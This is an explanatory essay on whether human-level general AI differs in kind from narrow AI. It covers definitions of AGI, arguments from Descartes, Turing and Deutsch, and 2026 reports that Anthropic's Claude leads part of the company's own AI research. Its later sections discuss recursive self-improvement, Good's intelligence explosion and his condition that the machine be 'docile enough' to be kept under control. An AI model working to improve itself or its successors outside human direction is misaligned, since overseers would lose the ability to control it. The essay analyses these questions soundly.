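# Whether human-level general AI would differ in kind from narrow systems, and how the threshold could be recognised

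## Narrow systems, general systems and the question

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any mathematician, and a good chess program beats every grandmaster, but neither can do anything else. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call such systems narrow because they perform only one task or a small family of tasks, however well. A general system can take on tasks across most kinds of human thinking, including tasks nobody built it for. It could argue about free will, then draft a contract, then plan an experiment, though perhaps less well than a specialist in each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a general system that matches people at most cognitive, as opposed to physical, tasks.

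Would a general system differ in kind from narrow ones, or only in degree? And how could anyone recognise the threshold, the point or period at which a system comes to match people across most cognitive tasks? A lot of money depends on the answers. The idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has steered trillions of dollars of investment, according to Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The article appeared two weeks after OpenAI suggested that its newest model might have reached AGI.

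### Breadth and depth

People who compare machines with humans tend to conflate depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and breadth is how many kinds of task it can do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by depth and breadth separately. It defines breadth as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025), so how broad a system is depends on how high that threshold is set.

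Suppose a tester picks *n* tasks and measures a system's depth at each task *i* as *dᵢ*, the percentage of skilled people it outperforms. For a bar *t*, the system's breadth *B(t)* is the share of the *n* tasks on which *dᵢ* is at least *t*. With ten tasks, one of them chess, a chess program has a depth of 100 at chess and 0 at everything else, so its breadth is 0.1 for any bar above zero. A mediocre all-rounder with a depth of 40 at all ten tasks has a breadth of 1 when the bar is 30. When the bar is 50, its breadth falls to 0, and the chess program counts as the broader system.

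Real systems lie near both extremes. Musser calls pocket calculators superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) general but barely articulate. Most current systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, which researchers often call jaggedness. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think this unevenness may last.

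The DeepMind scheme proposed by Morris and colleagues grades depth finely but has only two values for breadth, narrow and general. It classes AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, as a "Virtuoso Narrow AI", according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). The virtuoso grade means performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-value treatment of breadth and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters, according to the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their objection seems right. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) had already pointed out that the DeepMind scheme doesn't specify which tasks, or how many, make a narrow system general.

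Even five levels cannot capture every difference between systems. *Physical AI* (2026), a study of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, argues that generality is always relative to a stated scope, a standard of performance and a budget of resources. It also points out that a system with many fragile skills has different limitations from one with a few reliable skills, and that no single score can express this difference.

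### The argument in five premises

The case for calling a general system fundamentally new can be set out like this:

1. A sophisticated philosophical debate draws on many capacities, in combinations that nobody can list beforehand.
2. A system that manages such a debate, and also matches people at most cognitive tasks, is not a collection of narrow tools.
3. Such a system could take almost any cognitive role that a person fills.
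4. That would be a fundamental change from systems built for one task.
5. No single day need mark the change.

Philosophy serves as the example because a debater about free will has to follow a long argument, remember what the other side granted, notice when a word has changed its meaning, invent a counterexample and judge whether an analogy holds. Which of these comes next depends on what the opponent says. If a debate used only twenty separable capacities, there would be 2²⁰ − 1 ways to combine them, a little over a million, and no designer could prepare a tool for each. The weak spot is the word "manages", because people have written down many debates about free will, and a machine that has absorbed them might reproduce the moves without being able to make new ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises the same worry about school and bar examinations. She told Scientific American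 that they fail to distinguish a machine that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly. The dispute over what a philosophical debate can show concerns premise 1 and how far such a debate can support premise 2.

By the same arithmetic, however, a designer needs only twenty tools, and something that picks the right ones at the right moment, to cover a million combinations. A defender of the argument will reply that the picking *is* the general ability. A critic will say that it only routes tasks to narrow tools, or that human minds are also collections of specialised tools. The psychologist Alison Gopnik takes a view close to the latter. She told the same magazine that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and that abilities can conflict, since young children learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman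 Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also disputes that human beings are general, and cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who grants that human cognition is general only in a limited sense.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to premise 2, which compares machines with people and so requires only a system about as general as a person, not one that solves every conceivable problem. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, also concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others. The criticism still leaves open whether there is one general ability or many separate ones, and premise 2 is much easier to defend if there is one.

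Premise 3 moves from tasks to roles, which is a bigger step than it looks. The essay *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term's shifting meanings, objects that most jobs are more than bundles of tasks because they require initiative, dealing with other people and adapting to change. A system could pass every separate test of a lawyer's skills and still be unable to run a case for eight months. One might answer that initiative and adaptation are also cognitive abilities, so a system without them does not yet match people. That is a fair answer, but it makes the condition in premise 2 much harder to meet.

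People who agree on all the earlier premises may still disagree about premise 4. Some think generality itself is what is new. Others think the change lies in the effects of machines filling human roles, however those machines work internally. Those who see only a difference of degree reply that each further task is a small addition and that nothing special happens at the human level. Goertzel, speaking to Musser, called that level "an arbitrary point", though he expects machines to go well past it. A person can also accept premise 4 and think the change has already happened.

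Premise 5 is compatible with all the others. Latin and French are different languages, even though nobody can name the day on which one became the other. As the notation above shows, the date on which a system first matched people at most cognitive tasks depends on the tasks chosen, the bar set and the share of tasks that counts as "most". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that the phrase "human-level intelligence" cannot define anything, because there is no agreed distribution of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities, and no fixed budget of resources at which to compare performances. That goes too far, if only because people regularly use words without exact boundaries. In a 2026 *Nature* comment, quoted by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but still count humans as clear cases of general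 intelligence and calculators as clear cases of its absence. Premise 5 would be in doubt only if the relevant abilities arrived together in one jump. The evidence about jumps therefore bears on it, as do the reasons for thinking the boundary vague and the proposals for drawing one by test or by rule.

### Three meanings of "qualitatively different"

Much of the disagreement over premise 4 arises because "qualitatively different" can describe how a system is organised internally, how its performance changes over time, or how it affects the world.

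General and narrow systems might differ in their inner organisation. A chess program consists of parts that serve chess, whereas a general system might use the same machinery for everything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes that large language models work this way. He told Musser that no clean line separates linguistic ability from reasoning in the models. In people, language is a distinct faculty, since brain damage can destroy a person's speech but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. If Agüera y Arcas is right, the models are organised differently from both a calculator and a brain. Settling the matter would require looking inside the system, because a bundle of tools and a single mechanism might earn the same test scores.

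Performance can rise suddenly without a change in a system's design, and a new design need not produce a sudden rise. A program's scores might jump when its builders enlarge it without redesigning it, while a new design's scores might improve slowly for years. Repeated measurements can test whether a rise was sudden. A smooth curve would refute that claim, but it would not refute a claim about how the system is organised.

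A system's effect on the world is a separate matter, because it depends on how people use the system. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to measurably change work, security or politics. The gaps between these stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, although software spreads faster than motors, so the comparison may not hold. A system can also have large effects without being general. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the subject for the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" for systems that bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *agi (disambiguation)*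 quotes him as deliberately leaving room for systems that lack many human abilities.

So a person can accept one of these claims and deny the others without contradiction. For example, an economist may expect upheaval from machines that contain nothing new in principle, while a neuroscientist may find a new kind of organisation in a model that hardly anyone uses.

### The term and its definitions

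The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. It warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, since it would not tire and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling.

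Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". By Goertzel's account, he did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" implied that everybody else's work was weak, which seemed an unfair description of a chess computer as strong as IBM's Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already given the term another meaning. "General" also recalled the general factor in psychology, a statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after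 choosing the title.

The new name implied criticism of other AI research. Mitchell told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and lost sight of its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" for everyone else's research, some of which later helped machines become more general.

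Many more definitions of general AI have appeared since, and most fall into three families. One family defines it by behaviour. Morris and colleagues, for example, ask what a system can do and how well, not how it does it. This makes testing easier, but it also means that a difference in internal organisation cannot count for or against a system.

A second family of definitions is based on a system's internal workings. Goertzel's definition from the period of the book, which *agi (disambiguation)* reproduces, requires "self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created. Legg and Marcus Hutter soon objected to requirements such as self-understanding and self-control, because an intelligent machine might not share humans' particular mental processes. Chollet's definition doesn't fit neatly into either family.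 He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. A tester can observe the learning from outside but has to know the system's history to interpret it.

The bluntest definitions are based on economic effect. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives one example: generating $100 billion in profits, a figure that reportedly comes from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Profit is easy to count, but it also depends on prices, competitors and sales staff. Apple made only slightly less than that sum in 2024, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, without needing a general system.

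In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorted definitions of AGI more finely and tested them on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychometric profile or skill acquisition. He could not reach a verdict under the economic definitions because he lacked evidence that the systems had replaced human labour. He did all the scoring himself, and newer systems have made the evidence out of date, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today. The disagreement between the definitions is harder to dismiss, because they measure different things. He notes that when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier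 model, their critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

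## The view that general intelligence is a difference in kind

Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) contains an early defence of premise 4 above, the claim that a general system would be fundamentally new. In it, René Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions as closely as possible, but he thought two signs would still distinguish them from people. Later versions of the argument are similar, except that their proponents think a machine could have what Descartes reserved for people.

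### Descartes's two signs

Descartes thought two signs would distinguish a machine from a person. The first is speech. He could not imagine a machine that arranges its words to answer sensibly whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest people can, though he accepted that one might utter words suited to what is happening to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when touched in another. The second sign is action. A machine might do several things as well as a person, or better, just as a clock tells the time more accurately than any person can without being thought clever. But it would fail at other things, and those failures would show that it worked from the arrangement of its parts and not from understanding.

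Descartes argued that reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a mechanism needs a particular arrangement for each particular act. He thought it morally impossible for a machine to hold enough arrangements for everything that happens in a life, which in the vocabulary of his time meant impossible for all practical purposes, not contradictory. His case against machines therefore depends on how many arrangements a life requires and how many a machine could hold, which one can at least try to estimate.

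Suppose that human thinking divides into 100 domains and that a designer has built a perfect tool for each. Many real tasks mix domains. For example, whether a hospital may stop buying a drug can depend on contract law, pharmacology and medical statistics. A hundred domains give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A designer who finished one tool every working day would need about twenty years for the pairs and roughly 650 for the triples. These figures overstate the work, since some mixtures hardly ever come up and a tool made for one triple might also serve for similar ones. But people can cope with odd mixtures without notice. A collection of single-domain tools can't do that by listing the mixtures beforehand, so it needs some way of combining its skills on demand.

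However, the arithmetic rules out only lists, not machines in general. Descartes could treat the two as the same because the machines he knew, such as clocks and automata, had their behaviour built into their parts.

### One machine for every computation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a machine without that limitation. He began with discrete-state machines, which move in clicks from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that turns a third of a circle every second unless a lever stops it, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. Two tables describe the wheel completely. One gives the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting, and the other gives the state of the lamp for each position.

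To imitate the wheel, a digital computer stores both tables and a number for the present position. Every second it reads the lever, looks up the next position, replaces the number and switches the lamp on or off. Someone who saw only the lamp could not tell the computer from the wheel. The same procedure works with the table of any other discrete-state machine, which is why Turing called digital computers universal. He added that the computer must be fast enough and have enough storage (the Manchester computer of his day had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states, against the wheel's three), and that somebody must programme it afresh for each machine it imitates.

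Descartes thought that each act required its own arrangement of organs. A universal computer removes the need for separate organs but not for separate instructions, so the work of covering 161,700 triples passes from the instrument maker to the programmer. An ordinary laptop is universal in Turing's sense, but it can't argue about free will until it has a program that can. Turing's result does show that if any discrete-state machine could sustain such an argument, a digital computer with the right program, enough storage and enough speed could too.

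Turing admitted that, strictly speaking, nothing is a discrete-state machine, because everything moves continuously, and that would include the brain. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, avoided this difficulty in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argued from physics that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could emulate any physical object in any desired detail. Since brains are physical objects, he concluded that AGI must be possible. The argument does not establish what the program would have to be like, and Deutsch thinks the difference in kind lies in the program.

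### People as universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch described what he called jumps to universality, in which a system improves bit by bit within a limited range until one more change gives it unlimited reach in its field. For example, a script with a separate sign for every word needs a new sign for each new word, whereas an alphabet can already spell words that nobody has coined. Deutsch thinks people made a comparable jump when they became "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. They do this by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, rather than by drawing on a stock of answers. A review of the book on Fourmilab calls the emergence of the human brain "a phase transition in the history of the Earth". Deutsch expected thinking machines to arrive by a jump as well. He thought that better and better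 imitation of human conversation would not lead to one, because universality, unlike imitation, does not come in degrees.

Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) argues that every improvement in chess programs since 1948 has come from confining their search more tightly to lines of play likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decline to play, prefer an interesting continuation to a winning one, or invent a different game. A chess program cannot have such ideas, because its designers made it good at chess by excluding them. Deutsch therefore called AI and AGI "almost the opposite of one another" in TNO's interview *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022). He also thinks that adding more predetermined functions to a program will never make it general, because even a program with every such function would be unable to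 change its own aims.

Deutsch's claim about narrowing fits chess programs much better than it fits language models, which are trained on text about nearly everything. He could answer that a wide-ranging imitation is still an imitation. But his argument would then depend heavily on whether there really was a jump in kind from apes to humans, and his evidence for one is thin. In the essay from the Oxford Martin School, he argued that because humans can create new explanations and apes cannot, the recipe for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that AGI researchers might lack only a single idea. However, a few genetic changes could also just make a brain grow to three times the size, which would be a difference in degree.

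The historical record is also awkward for Deutsch. He accepts that people invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years after they began to think, and he explains this by cultures that suppressed every departure from tradition. He may be right, but an observer who judged our ancestors by their inventions would have missed the change entirely, so on his account a difference in kind might not show in behaviour for a very long time. He also offers no test that would reveal it. He writes that an AGI has no fixed criterion of successful output, and he falls back on the supposition that we'll know one when we see one.

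### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, locates the change in the imitation of human talk, where Deutsch said it could not be. Musser reports his suggestion that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase resembles a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if an efficient way to solve it would also give an efficient way to solve every other problem in the class. Agüera y Arcas uses it more loosely, to mean that a system that masters language thereby acquires a much broader capacity.

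Training a model on the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word pushes it to pick up whatever knowledge and skills the texts depend on, and people write about everything. Multiplying helps it predict the word that follows "three coffees at two pounds each come to", and weighing the evidence helps it predict the verdict at the end of a trial report. Agüera y Arcas (2025) makes this case in *What is Intelligence?*, using as his main example LaMDA, a large model that Google had in 2021. LaMDA was simply a next-word predictor, yet it could perform an unprecedented range of language tasks, pass many aptitude tests and hold an interesting, if imperfect, conversation. He writes that nobody had expected this. He also argues that prediction and intelligence are the same thing, which is a much stronger claim than that learning to predict text produces broad abilities.

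His idea also suggests an answer to the problem of mixed tasks. If each of 100 specialist tools used its own format, a designer would need 4,950 translators to connect every pair. If they all used one shared language, each tool would need only one translator, or 100 in total. A model that handles law, pharmacology and statistics in the same words needs no translators, and it can handle combinations of them that nobody prepared it for. Such a model would differ from the set of tools in how it is organised, not just in how many skills it has.

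A model that had "mastered" prediction in the sense of predicting perfectly would need every ability that ever affects a text, but real models are imperfect, and a small average error can hide a missing ability. If one word in 10,000 depends on a long chain of reasoning, a model that gets all of those words wrong and every other word right is still correct 99.99 percent of the time. Agüera y Arcas could reply that further training works on whatever errors remain, so models eventually learn the rare abilities too, though last. That may be right, but until it happens, testers can't infer from fluency alone which abilities a particular model has learned and have to check them separately.

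Two people who believe that general intelligence differs in kind can still disagree about which machines have it, so settling that question takes a further argument. Agüera y Arcas counts some systems as generally intelligent that Deutsch's theory would exclude, and Descartes would presumably have had to treat sensible answers to any remark as a sign of reason.

### Whether universal computers imply universal minds

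Turing's result is mathematical, but that does not make a similar claim about minds equally certain. In a comment on the Daily Nous article about AGI, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing would have extended universality from computation to intelligence. A universal machine can run any other machine's algorithm, but generally much more slowly. Easwaran thinks the natural way to read Turing is that intelligence consists in behaviour that suits a range of circumstances. If so, speed is presumably part of intelligence, and the slower machine could be much less intelligent. He added that the intelligence might belong to the imitated machine's code rather than to the machine that runs it.

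A person who has never played chess could work through a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper. If the program examines a million positions a second for ten seconds, it examines ten million. At one position a minute, without sleep, the person would need nineteen years to reach the same move, and still couldn't explain why it was good.

Deutsch argues that human brains can think anything that an AGI can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can equalise. On the podcast Naval he made the same point about aliens, whose computers could be faster than ours and have more memory but could not compute anything that ours cannot. He was replying to people who fear that AGIs would see humans as humans see insects, but his argument would also answer Easwaran's point about the nineteen years, as far as speed goes.

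It doesn't deal with skill, because doing the calculation faster wouldn't teach the person any chess. Here Deutsch has to rely on his other kind of universality and say that the person could, given time, study the program and come to understand the move. That may be true, but no theorem about computers implies it. It also seems hard to refute, because a human critic can't produce an idea that no human could grasp. Deutsch accepts most of what Easwaran needs. In the Oxford Martin School essay he insisted that what an AGI does is "qualitatively different" from what any other program does, and all those other programs run on universal computers. So if universal thought exists, it is a property of certain programs, and the case for it has to rest on what those programs can do.

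### Routers and look-up tables

A general system might only be routing tasks to narrow tools. The arithmetic about triples doesn't rule this out, because a router needs only a hundred tools, not one for each of the 161,700 ways to combine three of them. Its users might never notice that it was a router. If so, good performance across many domains would be no evidence of a new kind of organisation.

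In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar but more extreme argument. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could in principle handle any task that people set and answer through a keyboard, but nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who programmed it. The table would be absurdly large, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of twenty words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe on common estimates. Maudlin grants this, but thinks that whether an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour at all is a separate question from how big it has to be. He also takes language models to have shown that such a system need not be bigger than the universe.

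One reply is that internal organisation doesn't matter. Agüera y Arcas treats two functions as equivalent if nobody can distinguish their outputs when the inputs are the same. He points out that a patient with an artificial kidney cares whether it does a kidney's work, not what it is made of. By that standard, a router that handles everything a general system handles is a general system. This position is consistent, but it seems to make Maudlin's table intelligent as well. It also means abandoning the idea that generality is a matter of internal organisation, which was one of the main reasons for calling it a difference in kind.

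A better reply is that a router able to cope with mixtures of problems that nobody foresaw would itself have the general ability, and would use the narrow tools as reference sources. In the hospital case, the pharmacology tool might report that the cheaper substitute is unsafe for some patients, so a clause about equivalent products may no longer apply. The router then has to detect that the legal question has changed, send the contract back to the legal tool with the new fact, and judge whether the two answers fit together. If its designer foresaw this mixture and wrote a rule for it, the router is only a longer list, and there are still 161,700 triples to cover.

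That argument covers a router that can handle everything, but not one that handles most pairs of domains, some triples and few larger combinations. If each handover between tools succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, a task with three handovers succeeds about 73 percent of the time, and a task with ten about 35 percent. Better handovers would gradually widen the system's range without ever making it a different kind of system. Testers could look for this pattern by setting tasks that combine more and more domains in unfamiliar ways. They would need to test people too, because people also make more mistakes as tasks grow more complicated.

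### Language and reasoning in people

The cases of brain damage mentioned earlier show that people can still reason after losing language, but they don't refute the claim that language is "AGI-complete". Agüera y Arcas's claim requires that anyone who masters language also acquires the other abilities, so a chess player who has lost her speech is not a counterexample. A counterexample would be someone who talked sensibly about chess, contracts and drug doses but couldn't reason about any of them, and it isn't obvious what such a person would be like. The cases also don't settle how much reasoning a learner could get from language, because someone who loses language as an adult has already had decades in which it could help to build other abilities.

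They do make it risky to draw conclusions about machines from people, and here Agüera y Arcas relies on his claim that language and reasoning are not separate in the models. He told Musser that the set of things one can ask a model to do "becomes open-ended". Musser adds that today's models can call on other computational modules where they are weak, so language gives them access to an ever-broader range of abilities.

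That addition fits badly with the denial. If a model passes its sums to a calculator, mastering language has taught it to recognise when it needs arithmetic and to call the calculator, but not to do the arithmetic itself. This makes it an unusually good router. One can defend this as generality, since lawyers also use calculators and consult doctors. But a model that gets its reasoning from language differs from one that uses language to get reasoning from other systems, and the second model's own abilities could be as uneven as those of any collection of narrow tools.

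## The view that the difference lies in the consequences

People who locate the difference in the consequences think a general system would be a fundamental change because of what it makes possible, and that its inner organisation matters only so far as it affects that. Similarly, an employer who uses a machine to check contracts, compare suppliers and reconcile accounts has little reason to ask whether it is one mechanism or a router with a hundred tools behind it, as long as the work is done correctly.

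Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" fits this view well because it defines systems purely by the size of the transition they bring about. The term avoids arguments about what counts as understanding, but nobody could confirm that a system was transformative until the transition was well under way. Recognising such a system earlier requires asking how a general system would produce these effects. The usual answers are that it would replace the people who work alongside narrow tools, speed up research on its own successors, and reach its goals in ways its operators had not foreseen.

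### Substitution

A company that translates its manuals by machine still needs people to decide which manuals to translate, notice when the program has garbled a safety warning, and decide what to do about it. Suppose the whole job used to take 100 hours, 80 of them spent on translating, and the program does that part in one hour. The job now takes 21 hours, which is a little less than five times faster. Even an instantaneous program would make it only five times faster, because the other 20 hours of work would remain.

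This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If a machine speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. The gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. The limit is 5 when the machine covers 80 percent of the work, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent. At 100 percent, the only limit is the machine's own speed. So a machine's breadth could grow in small, even steps while its effects grew slowly for a long time and then very fast. This is probably the best reason to think a difference of degree in ability could produce a difference in kind in consequences.

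Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run into the same limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a company study in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising the AI rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. A system that could do this work well enough to be left alone would remove most of the waiting.

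However, people supervise for more than one reason. Some supervision is cognitive work, such as finding the error in a program, and a general system could do it by definition. But a hospital may also want a doctor's signature because it can hold the doctor responsible, and better reasoning does not make an AI system accountable in that way. Adoption can also be slow. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, far less than the 69-year gap between these two.

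### Good's argument about feedback

Research on AI is also cognitive work. The statistician I. J. Good saw what might follow from that in the 1950s. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it runs roughly as follows:

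1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition, but the transcript *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* includes it.

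Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault. Step 4 needs more support, because a machine could design a better successor without successors arriving ever faster. Improvements might get harder to find as quickly as the machines get better at finding them. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which was too strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later reframed the question in terms of the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He called this an open problem.

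The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in the same transcript, thinks reaching human-level AI will be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so that second step may be quick. If he is right, Goertzel could still call the human level an arbitrary point on a scale of ability, but it would matter because it is roughly where machines stop needing people's help to improve.

### AI research by AI in 2026

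AI companies now use their models to build new ones, so Good's argument is no longer only a thought experiment. At the end point of this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, a system would design and develop its own successor with no human involvement. No company claims to have reached that point.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of its progress in that direction. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It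 collaborated on or led more than 90 percent, but did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. So the company's own product did the grading, and a generous grader could easily mistake close collaboration for leadership. The index also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the research. A lab where AI led a quarter of the tasks might gain little speed if the slowest steps were all among the rest.

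OpenAI said in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The best evidence on speed is newer and comes from outside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The team found that since October 2025 these scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with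 a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If 80 percent of the extra speed is simply subtracted, a pace of 2 times the earlier rate would have been about 1.2 times without AI assistance.

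There are reasons to doubt these numbers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the 80 percent figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

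Even so, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in May 2026 that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

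Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Some of this gap is probably because employees overestimated their productivity. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it warned that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Amdahl's law may again explain the rest, since a researcher who writes code twelve times faster still has to wait for the experiment to run.

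### Whether the loop sustains itself

An acceleration becomes an explosion only if it sustains itself, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not strong enough for that. METR's report came out two months later. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) helps show how much it changes by dividing the loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

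Each stage of the loop can be given a number: *a* is the percentage by which research labour rises when capability rises by 1 percent, *b* is the percentage by which total effort rises when labour rises by 1 percent, and *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when effort rises by 1 percent. Each trip round the loop multiplies a small improvement by *r* = *abc*. With made-up values of 4, 0.25 and 0.5, *r* is 0.5. An initial gain of 10 units then leads to further gains of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, for a total of 20 including the first. If *b* is 0.6 instead, *r* is 1.2 and the further gains are 12, 14.4, 17.3 and so on, growing until *a*, *b* or *c* falls enough to bring *r* down to 1.

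In the first case the loop doubles the total gain and still dies out, so METR's doubling is not enough to show that *r* is above 1. Much depends on *b*, which is low if compute is scarce, because a thousand extra researchers sharing the same chips would mostly be waiting to use them. Davidson thinks the report shows that *a* is much larger than he had believed, but he learned less from it about *b*. Anthropic's pace doubled without compute holding it back, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. However, compute could still become the constraint later, and some new methods may work only in larger models. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but he thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

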